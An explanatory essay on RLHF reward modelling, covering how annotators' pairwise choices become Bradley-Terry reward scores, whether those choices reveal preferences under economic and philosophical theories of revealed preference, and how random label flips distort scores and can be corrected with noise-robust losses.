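# Do Annotators' Pairwise Choices Reveal Preferences? Framing, Noise and Correction in Reward Modelling

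## How an annotator's choice becomes a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgements of their output. An annotator, someone paid or asked to compare or rate AI responses, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Engineers use many thousands of these picks to train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Each pick records only that someone clicked on one answer rather than another, once, on a particular screen, but researchers call the picks "preference data" and usually take them as evidence of what people prefer.

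Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as the method's primary reference. They trained software agents to play Atari games from people's choices between stretches of play. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the method to build InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods with slight changes to the data collection. The method appeals partly because people can often recognise the better of two answers even when they could not write it themselves or state a rule for scoring it.

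By 2026, human comparisons are one of several sources of training signal. When a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem or code that has to pass tests, developers reward correctness directly, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For other tasks, a language model often judges the answers. Lambert estimates that an AI judgement costs less than one cent, while a human one costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten. He thinks preference training mostly shapes style and subtle qualities that are hard to quantify, and he cites work that sends difficult comparisons to people and the rest to models. The leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though their mix of human and AI data is not public. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. The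 claim that human labels have little bias is less certain, because it depends on how much annotators' answers change with the conditions under which they are asked.

### One label from start to finish

In one example prompt from Lambert's book, a user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. Response A warmly acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick practice run and tells the user it's fine to rest. Response B bluntly tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking it. The advice is much the same, and neither answer is wrong.

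Both responses normally come from the model that the company wants to improve, or a closely related one. By then, a first round of training on example answers has taught the model to reply to requests instead of merely continuing the text. Before seeing the responses, the annotator reads instructions, which can run to many pages of priorities and corner cases. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, had guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. The designer, meaning whoever decides how to collect, clean and model the labels, has therefore influenced what counts as "better" before the annotator chooses. Lambert lists whether professional annotators follow such instructions or their own values among the field's open questions.

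A choice is the observable act of picking one option under particular conditions. An annotator who clicks on A makes a choice, even if she only wants to finish her queue quickly. A preference is a person's comparative evaluation of two options, which a choice may or may not express. An annotator who thinks A, the warm reply, is better has a preference for A, even if she clicks on B by accident.

Each label in the dataset records which of two responses an annotator chose for a given prompt, though the annotation screen may well have collected more than that. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, annotators marked their answer on an eight-point scale from strongly favouring one response to strongly favouring the other, and the researchers reduced each mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

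The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. It takes in a prompt and a response together, and training raises its number for A relative to its number for B. Its purpose is to score responses that no annotator has seen. In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT) and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. An annotator's choice of a warm reply thus pushes the language model very slightly towards warmth in its replies to other people.

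Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model to the pairs in a single step. This method relies on the same assumption about how annotators choose.

### The Bradley-Terry model

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has also served to rank sports teams from their match results. Give each response a score r. The probability that an annotator chooses A over B is then

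P(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic (or sigmoid) function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. The rationality parameter β sets how closely the designer assumes choices follow score differences. If β is zero, the annotator is equally likely to pick either response. If β is very large, she almost always picks the higher-scoring one, even when the scores are close.

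If β is 1 and the warm reply scores one point more than the blunt one, then P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 1 / 1.368, or about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose the warm reply 73% of the time. A gap of two points gives 88% and a gap of three gives 95%.

Training runs this in reverse, from choices to scores. For each label the engineers compute a loss,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

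and adjust the reward model to make the average loss over the dataset as small as possible. Say the gap currently stands at one point in favour of A. A label for A then costs 0.31 and a label for B costs 1.31. The slopes matter more than the costs. At this gap each label for A pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.27, and each label for B pushes them back together with a force of 0.73. If 100 annotators label the pair and 73 of them pick A, the pushes cancel (73 × 0.27 is the same as 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays put.

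With β at 1 and plenty of labels, the score gap settles at the logarithm of the odds that annotators choose A. The gap measures how often people pick A. Whether it also measures how much better they think A is depends on who the annotators are. Suppose 100 annotators all lean mildly towards warmth, and each would pick the warm reply about 73% of the time. Now suppose instead that 73 annotators always want warmth and 27 always want bluntness. Both groups produce the same labels on average and the same one-point gap, but the formula does not describe how anyone in the second group chooses.

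In practice nobody collects 100 labels for one pair. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard that also uses Bradley-Terry scores. The leaderboard had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. A response in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in only one, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores reliably requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N.

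The procedure still works because the reward model computes each score from features of the text instead of estimating every score separately. The 73% for our pair would therefore come from clicks on many other pairs that the network represents as similar. This is also how reward models can score new responses. But it means that anything odd about the conditions under which annotators made those other clicks can affect the score of a response they never saw.

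### What the labels cannot fix

The formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the predicted probability unchanged, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The zero point can also differ from prompt to prompt, because the two replies in a comparison nearly always answer the same prompt. The labels therefore don't show that a reply about presentation nerves with a score of 4 is better than a reply about tax law with a score of 2.

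The size of a point is arbitrary too. Because β multiplies the score gap, the data determine only the product. A gap of 1 with β at 1 predicts 73%, and so does a gap of 2 with β at 0.5, or a gap of 0.5 with β at 2. Developers normally get round this by fixing β at 1 and letting the scores absorb it, and the formula in Lambert's book has no rationality parameter at all. (Readers of RLHF papers will meet a β there, but it generally stands for the strength of the penalty on drifting from the starting model.)

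Fixing β is mathematically harmless, but it hides why two replies received similar scores. The annotators may have been careful and seen little difference between the replies, or careless and missed a large difference they would have seen if they had looked. A designer can't tell these cases apart from the labels alone, and would need something else, such as repeated questions or an assumption about how careful the annotators were.

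Sun and colleagues argue that the exact scores matter less than they might seem to, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to pick the best one. This is true for picking a response, but not quite true for the reinforcement learning stage described above, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty on drift. Developers therefore end up tuning the scale by trial, even if they don't think of it that way. The argument also assumes that the ranking is correct, which is a bigger concern than the scale.

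### What the label leaves out

The label "A over B" doesn't record why the annotator chose A. She may have liked A's warmth, its practical tip about a single practice run, or its length. The reward model can learn which of these features to reward only from other labels.

The label also omits how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response, once the eight-point rating has been reduced to a binary one. Most developers train only on which response was chosen. Meta tried to keep some of the information about strength in Llama 2 by requiring a larger gap between reward scores when annotators had rated the responses further apart, but dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank at larger scale.

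The label also doesn't show whether the annotator had any view at all. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT showed him two answers with very similar content and asked which he preferred. Some interfaces have a button for a tie, but the eight-point scale has no midpoint. An annotator with no opinion must still choose a side, and her label looks the same as one from an annotator who had a preference.

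The last omission is the frame, by which I mean a feature of how a comparison is presented (wording, order, layout), as distinct from the responses compared. Moving the warm reply from the left of the screen to the right changes the frame but not the replies. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert includes the interface and the framing of the comparison among the things a reward model compresses into one number, along with helpfulness, honesty, tone and the annotator's culture.

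Labels can be wrong in two ways, which the formula handles very differently. The first is random noise, which favours neither response systematically. For example, a tired annotator who sometimes hits the wrong button is as likely to choose A by mistake as B. Bradley-Terry allows for some of this noise, since it always gives the lower-scoring response some chance of being chosen, and a greater chance when the scores are close. Sun and colleagues make a similar assumption about annotators, based on psychological research into how hard it is to tell nearly equal options apart.

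A systematic distortion is a shift in choices in a predictable direction, caused by something the designer judges irrelevant. Annotators would produce one if they skimmed and so picked the left-hand reply more often than its content deserved. The formula can't account for this shift, because its only inputs are the two scores. If the warm replies were usually on the left, training would attribute the left-hand side's advantage to warmth. The definition also depends on the designer's judgement. Screen position is clearly irrelevant, but two sensible designers could disagree about a friendly tone that makes a poor answer more attractive.

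The Bradley-Terry model makes assumptions about how people choose that could be false. If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will choose A over C 88% of the time, because the score gaps add up. If they favour C over A instead, no set of scores will fit. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, worked out what follows when the assumptions are true. They suppose that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution, which puts a positive weight on every possible response, and chooses between any two responses in proportion to their weights. This is the Luce choice rule from psychology, which is the Bradley-Terry formula used as a description of behaviour. Given that rule, they prove that the best-fitting reward for a response equals the logarithm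 of its weight, up to an additive constant. In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons generated by the rule, a small neural network recovered the hidden weights closely.

The simulated annotator followed the rule because the researchers had programmed it to. For human annotators, Dumoulin and colleagues say that which rule is right is essentially an empirical question, and they call a designer's wrong choice "annotator misspecification". Sun and colleagues observe that the founding papers, including those of 2017 and 2022, borrowed the model without stating their assumptions about annotators. This leaves open what must be true of annotators for the scores to measure their preferences.

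## What it takes for a choice to reveal a preference

Economists have argued about inferring preferences from choices since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed to do without preferences. The theory he inherited explained what people buy by the utility they get from it, but nobody had found a way to measure utility. According to Wong's history, *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson wanted a theory of the consumer built only from things an economist can observe.

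Economists now call Samuelson's central assumption the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a person who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. Suppose a shopper buys apples on Monday when she could have afforded pears. She breaks the axiom if she buys pears on Tuesday when she could still have afforded apples. If she keeps buying apples instead, she has revealed a preference for them.

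The weak axiom rules out a contradiction between two options, but not a loop through three or more. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker introduced what became the strong axiom, which forbids loops of any length. The encyclopedia entry *Revealed Preference* explains that if a consumer's choices satisfy the strong axiom and a continuity condition, some utility function would produce exactly those choices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of choices. Beck (2024) notes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that economists now use these results to predict people's choices in unobserved situations from their choices in observed ones. A reward model makes the same kind of prediction, with a neural network in place of the utility function.

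AI researchers have mostly adopted the idea without discussing it. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers never define values and use preferences as a stand-in, which Smart and colleagues trace to revealed preference theory. But annotators' labels fit that theory only loosely. Economists usually distinguish revealed preferences from stated ones, which people report when asked. An annotator clicks on a reply because someone has asked her which is better, so her label is more like a survey answer than a purchase.

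### Two meanings of "prefers"

On the behavioural reading of the theory, "she prefers x to y" means only that she picks x, or would pick it, when she can have either. On the mental reading, a preference is an evaluation in her mind, and her choice is evidence of it. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) defends the mental reading and compares preferences with electrons, which are real even though nobody observes them directly.

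The usual objection to the behavioural reading is that choices also depend on beliefs. Beck repeats an example in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam prefers wasabi would make bad predictions about Sam's next meal. Beck also points out that a preference can't explain a choice if it is nothing but that choice, because "I chose the vegetarian dish because I prefer it" would then mean only "I chose it because I chose it".

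The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who has worked out the mental reading in detail, defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation. A person prefers x to y if she judges x better after considering everything relevant. Taste, cost, duty and manners all go into the preference, and her beliefs then connect it to what she does. On this definition, nobody chooses against her own preferences, because her evaluation already includes whatever might have changed her choice.

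Amartya Sen thought economists expected too much of a single preference ordering. In a 1977 passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he wrote that they expected it to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. He added that a person "must be a bit of a fool" if she has no use for the distinctions between these.

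Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest would like the last apple in the fruit basket but takes nothing, because taking the last one is rude. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. She therefore chooses to take nothing rather than an apple in the first case, and an apple rather than nothing in the second, though both options are available each time. This breaks the weak axiom, even though her behaviour is sensible.

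An economist can restore consistency by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different options. But he could make any two choices consistent this way, so he has to know which differences matter to the guest, and that requires knowing something about her manners.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that the theory needs some facts about people's minds, but thinks the concession is small. As Beck describes Thoma's proposal, the economist should describe options in a way that is consistent with the chooser's beliefs about them. The description should also include any feature the chooser perceives if her choice depends on whether she believes it is present. On this approach, Sam chose "what seems to be avocado cream", and the guest declined "the last apple". With options described this way, a preference can still be a pattern of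 choice.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, explains why this would be worth having. People choose from habit, impulse, obligation or careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about the process. If a model fits the resulting choices well, an economist can use it without settling that disagreement.

Beck replies that Thoma's test brings back what Thoma wanted to avoid. A feature changes a choice because the chooser cares about it, so finding out which features to include amounts to finding out the chooser's preferences. Thoma could answer that an economist can learn which features matter by watching how choices vary, without a theory of motives. Both think we learn little from a choice until we have described the options as the chooser saw them, and this agreement matters more for reward modelling than their dispute.

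### What the annotator is choosing between

Sen's guest gets to eat the apple if she takes it, but an annotator who picks the warm reply to the panicking presenter gets nothing comparable, because she has no presentation tomorrow. She gets the next item in the queue, her pay and perhaps a reviewer's opinion of her work. Strictly speaking, she is choosing between submitting "A is better" and submitting "B is better".

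On the behavioural reading, "she prefers A" means that she submits A under these conditions. There is no underlying evaluation for a label to misreport, so a reward model succeeds fully if it predicts her submissions accurately. This position is coherent, but it gives no reason to build an assistant around the predictions. A developer who claims that users will find the higher-scoring reply better is claiming more than the behavioural reading supports.

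Under Thoma's rule for describing options, if the annotator notices that A is on the left and would choose differently if it were on the right, then the option is "A on the left", and any preference concerns that option. Economists can handle such cases with choice functions that take the frame as an extra input, but a standard reward model has no such input.

On the mental reading, the label is evidence of an evaluation, and to interpret it we need to know what the annotator believed. She may pick the warm reply because she thinks a single run-through is the best cure for nerves. If she learned that several work better, she would pick the blunt reply, though she would still want the same thing from advice. Similarly, an annotator who picks a confident but false answer about tax law may care about truth as much as anyone but mistakenly believe the answer is correct.

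Her beliefs about the task also matter. She might find the warm reply cloying, suspect that a panicking stranger would welcome it, and have guidelines that favour brevity. Her choice could be based on any of these.

On Hausman's definition, a preference is a total evaluation, so the annotator's preference takes into account the guidelines, her pay and her wish to finish the queue. Her click expresses a preference for submitting A, but inferring how she evaluates the replies takes a further argument.

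Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the related argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that alignment techniques confuse judgements under a particular norm with all-things-considered preferences. A skating judge may give the cleaner routine a higher mark but enjoy the other more. A developer who wants truthful, helpful replies may find such judgements more useful than reports of what annotators enjoyed. But if annotators are acting as judges, the quality of the labels depends on the standard they apply and how well they apply it, and "preference" is a poor description of the data.

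### Why the usual data cannot catch an inconsistency

An economist who doubts that a shopper has stable preferences can check whether the shopper's choices violate the axioms. Reward-modelling datasets give designers very little opportunity to do the same.

When an annotator chooses between two replies, she can violate the weak axiom only if she sees the same pair again and chooses differently. She can violate the strong axiom across different pairs, but only if the pairs share replies and form a loop. In the typical dataset that Sun and colleagues describe, each reply appears in a single comparison, so consistent scores exist for any set of choices, such as 1 for every chosen reply and 0 for every rejected one. Every set of choices therefore satisfies the strong axiom, even if the annotators clicked at random.

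A third reply makes a test possible. Let C be a curt message with a detailed rehearsal plan. Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to pick the reply with clearly sounder advice, and to pick the warmer reply if the advice is about equally sound. The advice gets slightly sounder from A to B and again from B to C, while the warmth falls. One annotator sees all three pairs:

- A against B: the advice is about equally sound, so she picks A, the warmer reply.
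- B against C: the advice is again about equally sound, so she picks B.
- C against A: the two small differences now add up to a clear one, so she picks C.

Her choices break the strong axiom, since no scores can satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, but not the weak axiom, since no pair has come up twice. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to her three labels gives all three replies the same score and predicts a 50% chance for each choice. Someone who chose by tossing a coin and produced the same loop would get the same scores, even though this annotator had a reason for every choice and followed her instructions exactly. As with Sen's guest, nobody could tell from the choices alone whether anything had gone wrong.

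Three replies also make a weak test. Three pairs can come out in eight ways, of which six correspond to a ranking and two are loops, so an annotator choosing at random passes 75% of the time. With four replies and six pairs, 24 of the 64 patterns are rankings, and the random pass rate falls to 37.5%. With five replies and ten pairs, it is about 12%. Asking annotators to rank several replies at once, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, produces many linked pairs but doesn't test consistency, because a ranking can't contain a loop.

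Unlike the axioms, the Bradley-Terry model also allows some inconsistency. If an annotator has a 73% chance of picking A over B, and her choices on two occasions are independent, she will contradict herself 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). A single reversal or loop therefore breaks an axiom without refuting the model, and a designer who wants to test the model needs to know how often each occurs. Suppose A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C. The probability of the loop above is then 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6%. The probability of the opposite loop (B over A, C over B, A over C) is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88, also about 6%. Under the model, the two loops are equally likely whatever the scores are. A designer who collected many such triples and found one loop far more often than its opposite would have good evidence against the model. Annotators who followed the guidelines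 above would produce that result.

Each triple has to come from one person, because a loop in pooled data may only mean that people disagree. If three annotators rank the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each annotator is consistent, but their pooled labels favour A over B, B over C and C over A, by two to one each time.

Passing the test would not prove much either. An annotator who always clicks on the longer reply will never produce a loop, and a utility function will fit her labels perfectly, even if she has not read the replies. Consistency is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for choices to express an evaluation of the replies. On the mental reading, evidence that an annotator's click reflects her view has to come from outside the label, for example from asking for her reasons or showing her the pair in a different layout.

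### Preferences that an AI should not follow

Even if labels accurately revealed people's preferences, it would still be unclear why an AI system should treat those preferences as authoritative, as Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Gabriel describes three problems. First, people prefer things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction or giving too much weight to the present, and sometimes because they want to hurt themselves. Second, they have preferences about how other people behave, some of them malicious, and counting these automatically could deprive others of freedom or happiness. Third, preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes Sen's observation that someone who has had few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to deprivation, and so may ask for less than she deserves.

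Gabriel mainly had in mind an AI system that observes one person and then serves that same person. In annotation, someone else lives with the result, so the problems are somewhat different. An annotator who likes flattery exposes strangers to its harms. One who disapproves of how a user lives can mark down a reply that would have helped him. Annotators who are used to poor chatbots in their own language might be satisfied with a mediocre answer. But judging for someone else may reduce some self-harming choices, since the annotator isn't the one panicking about tomorrow's presentation.

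Replacing revealed preferences with informed ones, meaning what people would want if they were rational and knew the facts, would correct for some of the ignorance. Gabriel points out that this means applying a corrective filter to people's actual choices, so the method is no longer strictly empirical. It also wouldn't remove the malicious preferences of well-informed people.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that revealed preferences mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may make the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. A developer who wanted to follow only the values would need more than choices to identify them.

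### Is a rough description good enough?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether people choose in anything like the way these models assume. They think RLHF and direct preference optimisation both rest on the view that human behaviour is well described as approximately maximising a utility function, and they reject that view.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in part that the rationality parameter β accounts only for noise in people's choices. Psychologists have found that people also err in predictable ways, for example by anchoring on a number they have just seen. A modeller could build in the known biases, but the list may be incomplete. She could instead try to learn the biases and the preferences together, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues her preferences and a person with the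 opposite preferences who acts against them.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, β(r_A − r_B) stays the same if we reverse the sign of β and of every score. An annotator who picks A 73% of the time may rate A one point higher and lean towards the reply she thinks better (β = 1), or she may rate B one point higher and lean towards the reply she thinks worse (β = −1). No number of labels could distinguish these two cases. Everybody reasonably assumes the first, but they do so because of what we know about people, not because of the labels.

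Scores also force a ranking, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. People sometimes face options that are good in such different ways that neither is better, yet they aren't equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democracy where one risks poverty and a rich country with no political freedom. The same can happen when an annotator compares two replies, A and C. If she were indifferent between them, correcting one awkward phrase in A should tip her towards it. If she can't weigh A's kindness against C's thoroughness, the correction may not help, but a forced choice produces a label in both cases.

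Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' last argument is that people construct preferences from reasons. People judge options by concepts such as honesty or helpfulness, trade these off if they can, and then decide. A score records only the outcome, so it predicts poorly in new cases where the reasons favour a different choice. The researchers would model the stages separately. They would also treat many apparent errors as the result of limited time and attention, and so give more weight to choices that people made after longer thought.

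One reply is that a reward model only has to be a useful approximation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede much of this, calling the assumptions of rational choice theory "wildly successful" and accepting that utility functions are useful because they are compact. Thoma's argument also supports this reply, since a model that fits people's choices can be useful whatever goes on in their heads. A defender could add that InstructGPT and ChatGPT were developed with this method, and that a richer model of the annotator doesn't help if nobody can collect enough data to fit it.

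The reply is good for the conditions under which engineers have checked the fit. They usually check a reward model by testing whether it predicts labels they held back from training, which come from the same annotators, working with the same screens and guidelines. Beck adapts an example of Thoma's that shows the risk. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before important meetings, to keep her nerves down. An observer who saw her only on ordinary days would conclude that she always prefers coffee. That conclusion would fit everything he had seen, but it would lead him to predict, wrongly, that she would drink coffee before her next important meeting.

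Reinforcement learning by design uses a reward model outside the conditions it was trained for, because it searches for replies that score higher than the ones annotators compared. If the reward model's errors are random, the search will sometimes settle on a worse reply than it could have found. If the annotators systematically gave a little too much credit for length, the search will repeatedly favour longer replies, and the accuracy check won't reveal this because the held-out labels contain the same bias.

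## Random error in labels and how it is corrected

In the usual model of random noise, an annotator forms an intended label, and an error then reverses it with probability e, the flip rate. (This e is not the e in the logistic formula.) Errors are independent of each other and occur at the same rate for every pair. For ordinary yes-or-no labels, statisticians often let the rate differ between the two classes, but *ROPO* (2024) explains that this is pointless for pairs because swapping the two replies turns one label into the other.

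Whether an error is random can depend on the software's designer as well as the annotator. Suppose an annotator clicks the left-hand reply without reading in a fraction s of cases. If each reply is equally likely to appear on the left, this habit adds only random noise, with error rate e = s/2.

A label can go against the better reply without being a flip. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the lower-scoring reply sometimes wins. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from that model, and 33.6% went against the higher score without any flips. Annotators also disagree. If 73 annotators want warmth and 27 want bluntness, all 100 labels can be correct, but the totals would be the same if all 100 wanted warmth and chose the wrong reply 27% of the time.

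### What flips do to the scores

Let p be the probability that the annotator means to choose A. The dataset records A if she means A and doesn't slip, or if she means B and does. The probability of a recorded A is therefore

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so flips shrink every probability's distance from one half by the same factor. As long as e is below one half, q is above one half exactly when p is, and the order of the two replies stays the same. If e equals one half, each label is equally likely to favour either reply, and if e is higher, the order reverses.

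The score gaps shrink less evenly. With e at 0.2, a Bradley-Terry model that fits the recorded labels for each pair perfectly would read the gaps as follows:

| True gap | Means to choose A | Recorded as A | Gap as read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 77.2% | 1.22 |
| Very large | nearly 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

If A beats B by one point and B beats C by one point, the gaps estimated from the noisy labels are 0.57 each. The gap between A and C should then be 1.14, but the table gives 0.99. No set of scores fits all three gaps, so flips make the data depart from the Bradley-Terry model even if annotators' intended choices follow it exactly. Lowering the rationality parameter β doesn't help, because β shrinks every gap by the same proportion. The error rate would also still fall towards zero as the gap grows, whereas annotators who hit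 the wrong button do so on obvious pairs too.

Researchers sometimes find flip rates above one half when they compare labels with an outside standard. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels for two simulated control tasks contradicted the programmed reward 60% and 55% of the time. Random labels would have contradicted it about half the time, so slips are an unlikely explanation. The annotators were probably judging by something other than the programmed reward.

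### How much error a reward model tolerates

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the effect of reversing labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels and then trained two kinds of reward model on them. One was DeBERTa, a small text-reading network with 86 million parameters, and the other was Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion. Wu then tested both kinds on 8,552 pairs whose labels had not been reversed.

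Wu tracked the reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen reply outscores the rejected one. According to a fitted curve, DeBERTa's margin halves when 16.3% of labels are wrong, and Gemma's when 32.6% are. Accuracy barely moved at first. DeBERTa's rate of picking the chosen reply fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% reversed, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

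The flip formula predicts roughly this pattern. Flips shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order, so they reduce the margin but not accuracy, which depends only on order. Small gaps should halve at a flip rate of 25% and larger ones sooner (a gap of 2 at about 20%). Gemma's margin shrank more slowly than that, possibly because one pass of training doesn't bring a network to its best-fitting scores.

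A halved margin need not do harm by itself, since a designer could double the scores, but the flips also changed the rankings. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently than it did when trained on the original labels. The correlation between its scores and length also rose, from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% corruption. Random errors in the labels thus produced a more systematic error in the scores, because the network relied more on length as the rest of the signal weakened.

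Wu also tested the reward models with best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses, so only the ranking of the responses matters. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the reward models to pick from up to 64 of them, and evaluated the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels.

 

With no corruption, selection raised the judge's score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption rose and vanished at 50%, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. More worryingly, every corrupted model's own scores kept rising with N, so a designer watching only those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving. But the judge was itself a reward model, so the test measures agreement with that model, not whether people would like the responses.

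The effect also depended on which labels Wu reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both networks, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu takes this as a warning, because annotators are least sure about close pairs. But reversing every close pair sets e to 1 for those pairs and 0 for the rest, which is harsher than anything uncertainty would produce. Annotators who can't tell two replies apart would pick the worse one about half the time. Sun and colleagues likewise assume that annotators' accuracy never falls below one half, however close the pair.

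### A loss that allows for flips

If the designer knows e, she can change the loss so that flips cancel out on average. Write L(y) for the ordinary loss on a label y and L(−y) for the loss on the opposite label. The corrected loss is

L*(y) = [(1 − e)L(y) − eL(−y)] / (1 − 2e).

Suppose the annotator means y. The dataset records y with probability 1 − e and −y with probability e, so the average corrected loss is

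(1 − e)L*(y) + eL*(−y) = [(1 − e)²L(y) − e(1 − e)L(−y) + e(1 − e)L(−y) − e²L(y)] / (1 − 2e)

= [(1 − e)² − e²]L(y) / (1 − 2e) = L(y).

The L(−y) terms cancel, and (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, so on average the designer gets the same loss she would have got from error-free labels.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) introduced an unbiased estimator of this kind for any loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applied it to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and showed that it also works for reward models.

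The correction adds e/(1 − 2e) to each label's push, in whichever direction the label points. When e is 0.2, this adds 0.33. At a true gap of one point, a label for A then pushes the scores apart by 0.60 instead of 0.27, and a label for B pushes them together by 1.06 instead of 0.73. After flips, about 64 labels in 100 are for A and 36 are for B. The corrected pushes therefore balance (64 × 0.60 ≈ 36 × 1.06), and the gap stays at 1 instead of shrinking to 0.57.

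The correction also amplifies the effect of wrong labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that, at a flip rate of e, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels. That is about 2.8 times as much at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times at 40%. The errors also cancel only on average, and a typical reply pair has a single label. With only one label, the corrected loss falls without limit as the gap between the two replies' scores widens, so training can drive a network flexible enough to memorise individual pairs to extreme scores. The proofs assume bounded scores, which rules this out.

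An older remedy, label smoothing, treats each recorded A as 80% A and 20% B. This has the opposite effect on the gap, because it applies the flips a second time. The noisy labels already reduce a true gap of 1 to 0.57, and smoothing reduces it further to 0.34. Smoothing can keep a model from becoming overconfident, but it doesn't recover the original scores.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on film reviews, training GPT-2 to continue them positively and using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. With 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO on the noisy labels reached 0.88, and DPO with smoothing 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the correction raised the result from 0.78 to 0.94. These results are good, but the test conditions were favourable because the simulated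 errors exactly matched the correction's assumptions.

Other researchers have found smaller benefits. In *CompassDPO* (2026), smoothing and robust DPO slowed the damage from random flips on a safety dataset, but both still did noticeably worse as the flip rate rose to 30%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to expect only modest gains in ranking. If flips are independent of the replies and the replies' features follow a bell curve, ordinary DPO already learns correctly which features make a reply better. Correction can then improve the scale of the scores and the calibration of the predicted probabilities, but not the ranking.

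### Where the flip rate comes from

The proofs for robust DPO assume that the flip rate e is known. In experiments on HH-RLHF, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best results with 0.1. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the same dataset is noise, because Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time. But if every pair had one right answer, and both parties missed it independently at rate e, they would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², and 63% agreement would imply a flip rate of about 25%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) classifies 38.97% of HH-RLHF as noise, compared with 3.58% of HelpSteer, another human-labelled dataset.

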